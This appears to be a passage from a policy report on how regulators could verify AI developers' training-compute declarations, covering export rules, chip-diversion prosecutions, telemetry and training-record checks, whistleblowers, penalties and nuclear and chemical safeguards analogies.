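It is also unclear how far existing law lets the Bureau regulate chip rentals. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau express power over remote access to controlled chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says a perceived gap in the Bureau's powers helped the bill pass. This uncertainty probably explains why the November rule regulates the movement of chips to a data centre and treats a new customer as if the chips had moved again.

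#### How much a cloud company can know

Cloud companies can use billing records to check customers against a compute threshold, which addresses their objection that they can't see what customers compute and that customers pay them partly for that privacy. For example, a customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days can perform only 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, even at full speed, so the provider can rule out a run of 10²⁶.

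For a customer that rents 50,000 chips for the same period, the maximum is 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the provider has to ask what the customer is using the chips for. It also has to ask whether the customer is renting elsewhere, since three providers could each host a third of a training run and see nothing above the threshold. A regulator could add the figures together if all three reported them, which is a good reason to set the reporting threshold for cloud companies well below the one for developers.

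### Investors who must ask about training compute

The US outbound-investment rule requires investors to establish a foreign developer's training compute. The Treasury Department issued it in October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers American investments in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that develop certain technologies. An AI system's intended use can trigger the rule, for example if it is for military purposes, but so can its training compute alone:

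| Operations used to train the AI system | Consequence for a US investor |
|---|---|
| 10²³ or fewer | No duty on grounds of compute |
| More than 10²³ | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |
| More than 10²⁵, or more than 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequences | Investment prohibited |

An investor is responsible for what it had reason to know, including what a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have found. It can ask the start-up for the size of its largest model and the amount of training data. A model with 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the investor may go ahead but must notify the Treasury. If the start-up forgot to mention 5 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning, and these count as training, the total is 1.13 × 10²⁵ and the deal is illegal.

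An investor is in a strong position to demand cloud bills and engineering records before it hands over any money. But both sides usually want the deal, and both benefit if the reported training compute is below 10²⁵ operations. Similarly, a server maker and its customer both benefit from ownership records that raise no concerns. Third-party reports are more independent than self-reports only when the third party would lose more from a false report than from a lost sale. The investment rule also produces no information about developers that don't take American money.

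### How reliable declarations about chips have been

Criminal cases show that some exporters and buyers have lied on a large scale. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At an assumed price of about $400,000 per eight-chip server, those servers would hold roughly 10,000 chips, or 13 times the November threshold if all were H100s.

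The same case shows how an inspection can fail. According to the indictment, a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers before a visit from the Commerce Department, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. Sun then made false statements to the inspecting officer about servers that had already gone to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The serial numbers would have matched the paperwork, but the dummy servers didn't work, so switching on a few of them would have exposed the trick.

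Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. The other two defendants have not, and the charges against them remain allegations. Super Micro was not a defendant.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds similar methods across five prosecutions, including using companies that looked legitimate, shipping through Southeast Asia and relabelling goods. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports another case, in which federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million.

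Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they can't show what share of declarations is false. Trade statistics give a rough idea of what investigators missed. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records sending to China. China registers where goods were made, while Taiwan registers where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which strongly suggests that they contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026.

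This is good evidence that many declared destinations were not final, although the dollar figure depends on how many of the expensive servers contained restricted chips. Their larger estimate, that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, comes partly from private sources and is harder to check.

Chips can also stay at the location the exporter declared but be used on behalf of someone else. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, ran Nvidia chips in the state of Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. Speedmatrix belongs to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which says it takes its export-control obligations extremely seriously. An inspector could not detect such an arrangement by counting the chips, because none would be missing.

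The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case sales of certain weaker chips to China if an independent laboratory tests each shipment and the buyer screens its remote users. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the seller claims, but the Bureau still relies on what the buyer says about who will use it.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

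A second government could supply figures to compare with the exporters' reports. On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects have begun operating.

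The duty will cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to present a bill in 2027. For now the ministry doesn't have details of the operators' Chinese customers.

The law could be useful because every legal shipment of advanced US chips to Malaysia now needs either a licence or a monthly report. If US records show 5,000 chips going to a site and the operator declares 3,000, officials in both countries would know which site to investigate. But a count of imports would not reveal chips that later left the country. To reveal those, operators would have to declare how many chips they still hold, preferably with serial numbers. The minister has not said whether they will have to do this. Electricity figures might show that a supposedly full building is idle, but they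 can't give an exact number of chips.

### Objections from industry

Operators in Malaysia have a fair complaint that they may not know who ultimately uses the chips they house. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, made this point to The Straits Times about colocation companies, which rent out space and power to customers who bring their own machines. Under the US rule, an operator who can't find out should not receive chips without a licence. That is harsh on a company that owns only the building, but without this requirement any customer could stay hidden by renting through one more company.

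Privacy is a problem because most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Tan suggests a secure reporting channel, so that the authorities can identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. This would work for reports to a government, but it helps less under the November rule, which sends customer information to the chip seller, a private company that may also do business with the customer's rivals. Operators would disclose much less if they could file ownership details directly with the Bureau, which would then tell the seller only whether the sale could proceed.

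The cost is harder to judge because the rule is less than three weeks old. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden at every stage of the supply chain. Supporters can reply that the checks apply only to the most advanced chips and that a single order can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The chip industry has made a stronger cost argument against adding tracking features to chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) opposes a bill that would require these features, which it calls costly and unproven.

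The largest burden so far comes from companies doing more than the rule requires. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, before the rule took effect, Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* (Leon) reports that sellers now refuse to supply providers that rent any capacity to Chinese clients, and that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Bankers have paused a proposed $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

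The sellers' caution makes sense, because losing one customer hurts them less than an export violation. But it effectively lowers the threshold from 758 chips to one. A Chinese company that wants 50 chips for an ordinary business purpose can legally rent them in most countries and has no need to hide. If every seller turns away the cloud provider it rents from, the company gains a reason to hide its identity by renting through another company.

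## Technical checks on a developer's report

A regulator can check a developer's report against the chips the developer used. Each chip has a top speed, and an hour spent on one job isn't available for another. If a regulator knows how many chips a developer owns or rents, it can estimate how much computing they did and compare that total with the uses the developer declared. It can also measure what individual chips are doing, re-run part of a training process or talk to the developer's staff. Researchers have tested some of these checks on single chips and small models, but the US, EU and UK arrangements that Ansari reviewed in April 2026 used none of them.

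### Reconciling chips with declared uses

The simplest check is what accountants call reconciliation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version for data centres. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, an inspector confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

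Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The developer declares 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for training a new model, 1.3 × 10²⁶ for serving customers and 0.7 × 10²⁶ for experiments. That leaves 0.3 × 10²⁶ unexplained, which is too little to train an undeclared model above the US threshold of 10²⁶.

But the total is an estimate, mainly because utilisation is uncertain. If it could be off by 30%, the margin the European Commission allows in a provider's own estimates, the error could be 0.9 × 10²⁶, nearly a whole threshold-sized run, and the unexplained amount could be anything from zero to 1.2 × 10²⁶. With a million chips, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁷, and even a 6% error is 1.8 × 10²⁶.

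| H100s, running for 90 days | Total operations | Share taken by a run of 10²⁶ | Share taken by a run of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | More than the fleet can do | 32% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 32% | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.2% | 0.32% |

A regulator can rule out an unreported run only if its error is smaller than the share in the table. For the smallest fleet, the chip count alone is enough to rule out a run above the US threshold. For the largest, the regulator would have to account for about 97% of the work at the US threshold and more than 99% at the EU threshold. A fixed threshold therefore becomes harder to check as fleets grow, even if measurements stay equally accurate. Raising the US threshold to 10²⁷ would restore the 32% margin for a fleet of a million chips, but it would also exempt models the government may want to know about. The alternative is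 to check individual jobs as well as the total.

Counting in chip-hours removes some of the uncertainty, because an inspector can establish how long a chip was in use without knowing its utilisation. The fleet of 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 47 million at 60%. A cautious regulator would therefore assume the highest plausible utilisation when deciding whether the leftover hours are enough for another run.

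The chip count has to come from a source other than the developer's report, such as export records, cloud bills or a physical inspection. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start inspections immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. If the count omits a building, the developer's report can match it even while a large training run is under way in that building.

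*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND-led survey that draws on 18 expert interviews, separates checking that a report is correct from checking that it is complete. To check that declared uses are correct, an inspector has to confirm that the developer produced its models as it said. To check completeness, the inspector also has to confirm that the developer has accounted for all the work in known data centres, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Reconciliation can help only with known data centres.

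### Workload logs and audits

Cloud companies' billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they don't cover chips that developers own.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a much fuller log. Under its plan, companies would slow AI development by moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable, and would prove they have done so with audited disclosures. The same log could support a compute threshold.

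Under the proposal, a developer records the chip-hours, chip type and time of every job. For research jobs, it also records the owner, the code, the data sets and any other jobs they started. For customer work, it records the account, the model and the number of tokens, and keeps the transcript unless an agreement with the customer forbids this. The developer then classifies the jobs, estimates how many chips stood idle and publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them.

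An auditor could use such a log to test a reported figure. Suppose a developer reports that a model took 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is about 63 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If the log links 84 million hours to the model, the true total may be 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the auditor would ask about the extra 21 million hours. They might have gone to discarded work that the law doesn't count, or to a round of reinforcement learning that the company left out.

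The log has a field for whether the text a model produces is later used in training. This matters because the European Commission's guidelines count the computing used to generate private training data. Measurements of the chips can't show this, because the chips do the same kind of work whether they generate an answer for a customer or for a training set.

The published summary would be much less useful for checking a threshold. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of computing goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% to idle chips. A reader can't tell whether the 64% includes one run above 10²⁶ operations or thousands of small experiments, so a regulator would need the log itself or an auditor's statement about each large model. The idle share also needs checking, because in a fleet of a million H100s, the 7% listed as idle could have performed 2.2 × 10²⁶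 operations in 90 days, more than twice the US threshold.

Dean and Larsen also propose that the company describe perhaps 30 projects from the research it says does not improve capabilities. The projects would be picked at random, with those that used more computing more likely to be picked, in proportion to their use. If 10% of that computing were in the wrong category, 30 draws would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time, although a reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

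Larsen and Dean (2026) concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to mislead the auditor. They argue that further measures could bring the error as low as about 6%, but this figure doesn't come from an actual audit. In a blog version of the proposal, they say that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

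Lifland (2026) makes the broader case for such audits in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, arguing that nearly any limit on AI development fails if a company can do the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. Reporting rules can fail in the same way, because an auditor with a perfect log of 90% of a company's chips knows nothing about the other 10%.

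### Readings from the chips

A regulator could check the log against telemetry, the measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use that chips report while they work. Training leaves a distinctive pattern in these readings because it takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model, and because the computer has to update the parameters regularly. Telemetry contains no code, data or model weights.

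*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether telemetry can distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs included training, running language models, mining cryptocurrency and scientific simulation. They then trained a classifier to sort the recordings into categories. It was right 98.2% of the time, caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

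False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from that figure. Suppose a regulator scans 1,000 jobs that a developer has declared as customer service, and 50 are really training. At those rates, the classifier catches about 49 of the 50 but also flags 29 correctly declared jobs, so more than a third of the alarms are false. That is acceptable if an alarm leads an inspector to check the log, but an alarm alone would be a poor basis for a fine.

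Rahman and Tajdari also ran training jobs disguised as other work, and retrained the classifier after each round. Against disguises it had not been trained on, the classifier averaged about 95%. In the hardest cases, where the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it detected 43% to 87%. It did better on groups of up to eight chips working together, where it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training. This is encouraging because large runs always use many chips, but a run above 10²⁶ operations would use tens of thousands.

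The results depend on genuine readings, but the operator normally controls the software that collects the readings and could alter them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for readings that the operator can't change, a signed channel for sending them to the regulator, and protection for the monitoring program itself. These safeguards matter less when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine.

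*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what a regulator could learn without trusting the chip or the computer it sits in. The method measures delays in calculations and memory access, which change when a chip is busy with other work. The resulting statistical signs of use could help test a claim that a chip is idle.

#### A separate power probe

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second, instead of using the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Parameter updates were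 the clearest sign of training, because the chip's power draw briefly drops while it moves data to and from memory.

Each of the four tested ways of disguising training slowed it by between 28% and 69%. When the classifier had not been trained on the disguise, it caught at least 99% of training in three of the four cases and 48–88% in the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the drop in power raised the figure for the fourth case to at least 98%. The test covered one chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, so it isn't yet known how well the method works on other hardware or on the largest models.

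The probe needs physical access to the server and probably a continuing presence on the site, but a regulator wouldn't have to put one on every chip. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, ten probes on randomly chosen chips would have a 98% chance of covering at least one of the roughly 32,500 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. In a fleet of a million, the regulator would need about 120 probes for the same chance.

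Sampling therefore works much better for large fleets than reconciliation does. The calculation assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes and that the operator can't move work away from the chips that have probes. Finding training on a chip proves little by itself, since developers train models all the time. It is evidence of an unreported run only if the log records a different use for the chip or the company can't link the work to a model it has declared.

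### Power use and satellite images

Readings from a chip don't help if the regulator doesn't know where the chip is. Large data centres are easier to find because they draw a lot of power and have conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

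At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 292 days to reach the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations and 29 days to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Satellite imagery should therefore reveal a site that can pass the US threshold in a few months, but could miss one that takes a month to pass the EU threshold. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so the size of training run that could go undetected will keep growing.

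A satellite image shows that a data centre exists but not what its chips are doing. Electricity use gives some indication. If a developer says a 100-megawatt site was idle all summer but the power company's meter shows it ran near full load, the statement is false. But a climate simulation can use as much power as AI training, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

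According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's public research had used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had concentrated on large sites, so a government could do better. Ownership was easier to trace, and Epoch assigned 15.7 million chips to particular companies. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to small known companies and unknown owners. If those 3.4 million chips are as fast as H100s, 1% of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days.

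Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden capacity is the weakest point of the international agreements they studied. They think inspectors could control known sites and track new chips even if the threshold fell. But as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites has to cover smaller buildings, which are more numerous and look more ordinary. Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

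### Records of a training run

An inspector who wants to confirm how a developer trained a model can ask for the training record and repeat part of the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with three parts:

- Chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory, in a form an inspector can retrieve later.
- Developers keep a transcript of each run, with the data, the settings and saved versions of the model, called checkpoints.
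- Governments track AI chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.

The inspector examines a random sample of chips and asks the developer to match each saved copy to a transcript. If the transcript is genuine, the inspector can calculate the total operations from the model's size and the amount of data. If no transcript matches, the chip has taken part in a run the developer didn't declare. With the transcripts alone, the inspector can check only whether a report is correct, but matching them to the chips also shows whether it is complete, at least for chips the inspector can reach. Shavit presented this as a design with several unsolved problems.

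#### Checking a transcript

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked on how to tell a genuine transcript from a false one. The most reliable test is to take one checkpoint, train the model on the data that the developer says came next, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because small hardware variations affect the arithmetic. The inspector therefore measures the reproduction error:

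error = distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints ÷ distance the model moved during that stage

"Distance" is the overall difference between two sets of parameters, and the denominator is the average of how far the parameters moved in the repeated and reported runs. If the parameters moved by 100 units and the repeated run ends 2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is 2%. An inspector would accept errors below a limit based on experience with honest runs.

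Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats a sample of its stages. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 stages and 50 are false. Repeating 20 randomly chosen stages would catch at least one false stage 64% of the time, and repeating 60 would catch one 95% of the time. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, 60 stages would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy almost 2,000 H100s for 90 days. Few regulators have that much equipment, although they could require the developer to pay for it.

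Choi and colleagues also found a cheaper test. A model does unusually well on text it has just learned from, and the advantage then fades. For any piece of text, the inspector can calculate:

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this text

If the developer used the text at the stage it claims, the model's memorisation of that text should jump at the next checkpoint. If the developer left out much of the text, many passages will show no jump. The inspector can test a small sample from every stage, because this requires running the model but not training it. This jump appeared in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

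The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used for the original run. They caught every attack that other researchers had published against similar schemes. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the checks are provably secure, and an inspector would probably miss a change to only a few pieces of data. Such a small change hardly matters for a compute threshold, because falsifying the total requires a large one. A bigger difficulty is that the inspector needs the training data and the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

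#### Later work on training records

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that makes the training record harder to change afterwards. At every update, the software calculates a short fingerprint of the model's parameters and adds it to a signed chain of entries. It also repeats some randomly chosen updates. A false update must either change the fingerprint or alter a great many parameters, and an alteration that large is likely to show up if the software repeats that update.

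Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. If the same overhead applied to a 90-day run, it would add about 17 days, which a leading developer would be unlikely to accept voluntarily. The practical version assumes that the developer can't forge or alter a deliberately obscured program running on its own machines. Liu and Sharma designed the system to make academic research easier to check, and cheats there have less money and less to gain than a company hiding a large run.

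In principle, a developer could prove mathematically that it had followed a stated training process without revealing the model or the data. These zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes nearly a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters, and leading models are many thousands of times larger. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes and as substantially harder than proofs that a finished model produced a particular answer.

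### Features built into chips

A chip could also count its own operations and report the total. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for monitoring an operator who wants to cheat. One alternative is to put thousands of small security circuits on the chip, each reducing an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another is to put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip.

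This kind of meter would address the main weakness of reconciliation, its reliance on estimated utilisation, by measuring operations directly. To find the total for one run, the regulator would still need to know which chips were used and when, and how much of the computation the law excludes.

None of these designs exists as a finished product. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the feature. If manufacturers started development at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Millions of older chips without the feature would remain in use.

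Devices installed next to the chips could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other, but their link to the outside would be just fast enough to send answers to users and too slow for efficient large-scale training. An inspector could then confirm, without seeing the group's code, that it was not part of a large training run. The limit would also hinder legitimate work.

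Training split across several sites or cloud companies is harder to recognise from any one of them, but Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect it.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large training run needs engineers, equipment and money, so many people inside a company usually know about it. One of them could tell a regulator about a run the company never reported, even if it used machines that no sensor covers and that are missing from every official list.

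Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, with many precedents in other fields. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. Interviews have the same weakness, although inspectors can check several people's accounts for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the developer's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence.

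Whistleblowing also requires an employee to realise that the company's report is wrong. Reports are usually confidential, so an engineer may know that a model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but not that the company told the government 0.9 × 10²⁶. A regulator could make whistleblowing more useful by requiring companies to show each training figure, before they file it, to the engineers who worked on the model.

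California's law already protects whistleblowers, and Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress pass federal protections too.

### Access and readiness

The checks differ a good deal in how much a developer has to reveal and in how soon a regulator could use them.

| Check | Can it confirm a reported total? | Can it reveal an unreported run? | Access needed | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
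| Reconciliation | Only roughly | Yes, at known sites, if the error is small enough | Chip counts and hours for each use | Possible with existing records |
| Audit of workload logs | Yes | Yes, if the log covers every chip | Code, data descriptions and some transcripts | Proposed in detail, not yet tested |
| Telemetry | No | Yes, at known sites, when compared with the log | Readings such as power and temperature | Tested on up to eight chips at a time |
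| Power probe | No | Yes, at known sites, when compared with the log | Physical access to servers | Tested on one chip |
| Satellite images | No | No, but they can reveal an undeclared site | None | In use for large sites |
| Re-running training | Yes | Only if the inspector matches records to chips | Weights, data and code | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
| Metering on the chip | Yes, with a list of the chips used | Yes, on chips that have it | Depends on the design | Years away |
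| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Yes, even at unknown sites | None from the company | Available now |

The most precise checks on a reported total require either the developer's secrets or chips that nobody has built. The checks that reveal the least about a developer's work can mostly show only something narrower, such as whether a chip is training anything at all. A regulator could combine the two kinds, starting with telemetry and asking for code or weights only when the readings don't match the log. This would spare honest developers most of the intrusion.

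Baker and colleagues list six largely independent layers of verification, three that use technology and three that rely on people. They expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research has progressed much further. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but that physical access could often replace missing technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, also concluded on 1 December, in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that the technical tools were not ready to deploy.

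Most of this research assumes that the cheater is a government with skilled hackers. A national regulator checking a company has an easier task, because it can demand records under threat of penalty, send inspectors and question staff under oath. It could begin with chip counts, log audits and interviews without waiting for new hardware.

### Penalties

A check deters false reports only if being caught costs more than the company gains. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 1% of that. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would reach $90 million over a 90-day run. The EU maximum of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. But if that company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of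 being caught, it might treat that fine as an expected cost of €30 million.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their disclosures through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53 and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully to avoid making false statements. The penalties would be less effective against a group of employees who hid the work from the company's leaders.

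An unreported run may be hard to prove when the only evidence is a gap in the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues point out that a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a violation. A law could likewise require a developer to keep a complete log and explain any gap large enough for a run above the threshold. If 80 million chip-hours were missing, the regulator could penalise the company for the missing records without proving what the chips had been doing.

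## Lessons from nuclear, chemical and financial declarations

Governments have relied for decades on declarations of nuclear material, toxic chemicals and large cash payments. These systems use numerical thresholds, as the new AI reporting regimes do, but they also have proven cases of missing declarations, and the AI regimes have none yet.

### Nuclear material

Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised by treaty not to build them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance. Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with plant records and their own measurements.

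The main threshold is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. The glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
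| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how small a loss of nuclear material they need to be able to detect. It is not a reporting threshold, so a country with only 2 kg of plutonium still has to declare it unless the IAEA grants an exemption. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* says the common description of it as the minimum needed for a bomb is wrong.

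Most AI rules use a single threshold to decide who reports, so a developer that wrongly believes its training run is below 10²⁶ operations files nothing. Under the nuclear model, everyone who owns or rents a large cluster would declare how they used it, and inspectors would have to be able to detect a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations. The regulator would then have a filing to check even if the developer had miscalculated. This would require many more reports, including from companies that only serve finished models.

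The times in the table help determine how often inspectors need to check. A cluster at the threshold of Executive Order 14110 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation, so a regulator applying the same logic would have to check at least monthly to catch such a run before it finished.

#### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors test a plant's figures with a simple balance:

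material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,980 kg and measures 512 kg at the end. That leaves 8 kg unaccounted for, which is one significant quantity. But if the measurements could be off by 1% of the year's throughput, the uncertainty is 80 kg, so the missing 8 kg could be a theft or a measuring error. A country might also take a significant quantity in many small amounts, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. The agency's examples of concealment include hiding a theft in the measurement uncertainty and replacing fuel with dummies. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were a version of the second method.

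Checking a developer's declared computing against its chips has the same weakness, because the margin of error for a large fleet can exceed the computing used in a whole training run. Inspectors also can't remeasure last year's computing the way they can reweigh plutonium, because the computing leaves only logs, saved copies of the model and electricity bills.

#### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

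Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. More precise measurements of the declared material would have done little to reveal this programme.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, which aimed to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept the protocol must also report items outside the ordinary accounts, such as uranium mines and exempted material, and give inspectors wider access.

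The IAEA also began to assess each country as a whole. Its analysts identify plausible ways a country could obtain material for a weapon, including through undeclared sites, and plan inspections around them. If they find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999. The agency doesn't claim absolute assurance, and the protocol binds only countries that agree to it.

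A regulator could do the same for a developer by listing the ways the developer could complete an unreported run of 10²⁶ operations. The developer might rent computing power from several cloud companies, use a foreign subsidiary or have a partner do part of the training. The regulator could then ask for chip orders, rental contracts and plans for new data centres, which correspond roughly to the uranium mines. These records would show capacity that the developer had left out of its declarations.

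### Toxic chemicals

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies declare their work with certain chemicals to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention groups the chemicals into schedules according to their danger and how much industry uses them. These are the main annual thresholds:

| Class | Example | A site must be declared above | Routine inspections above |
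|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents with very few peaceful uses | Sarin | 100 g, for medical or research laboratories | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2: mainly ingredients of warfare agents | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | 1 tonne for most ingredients | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

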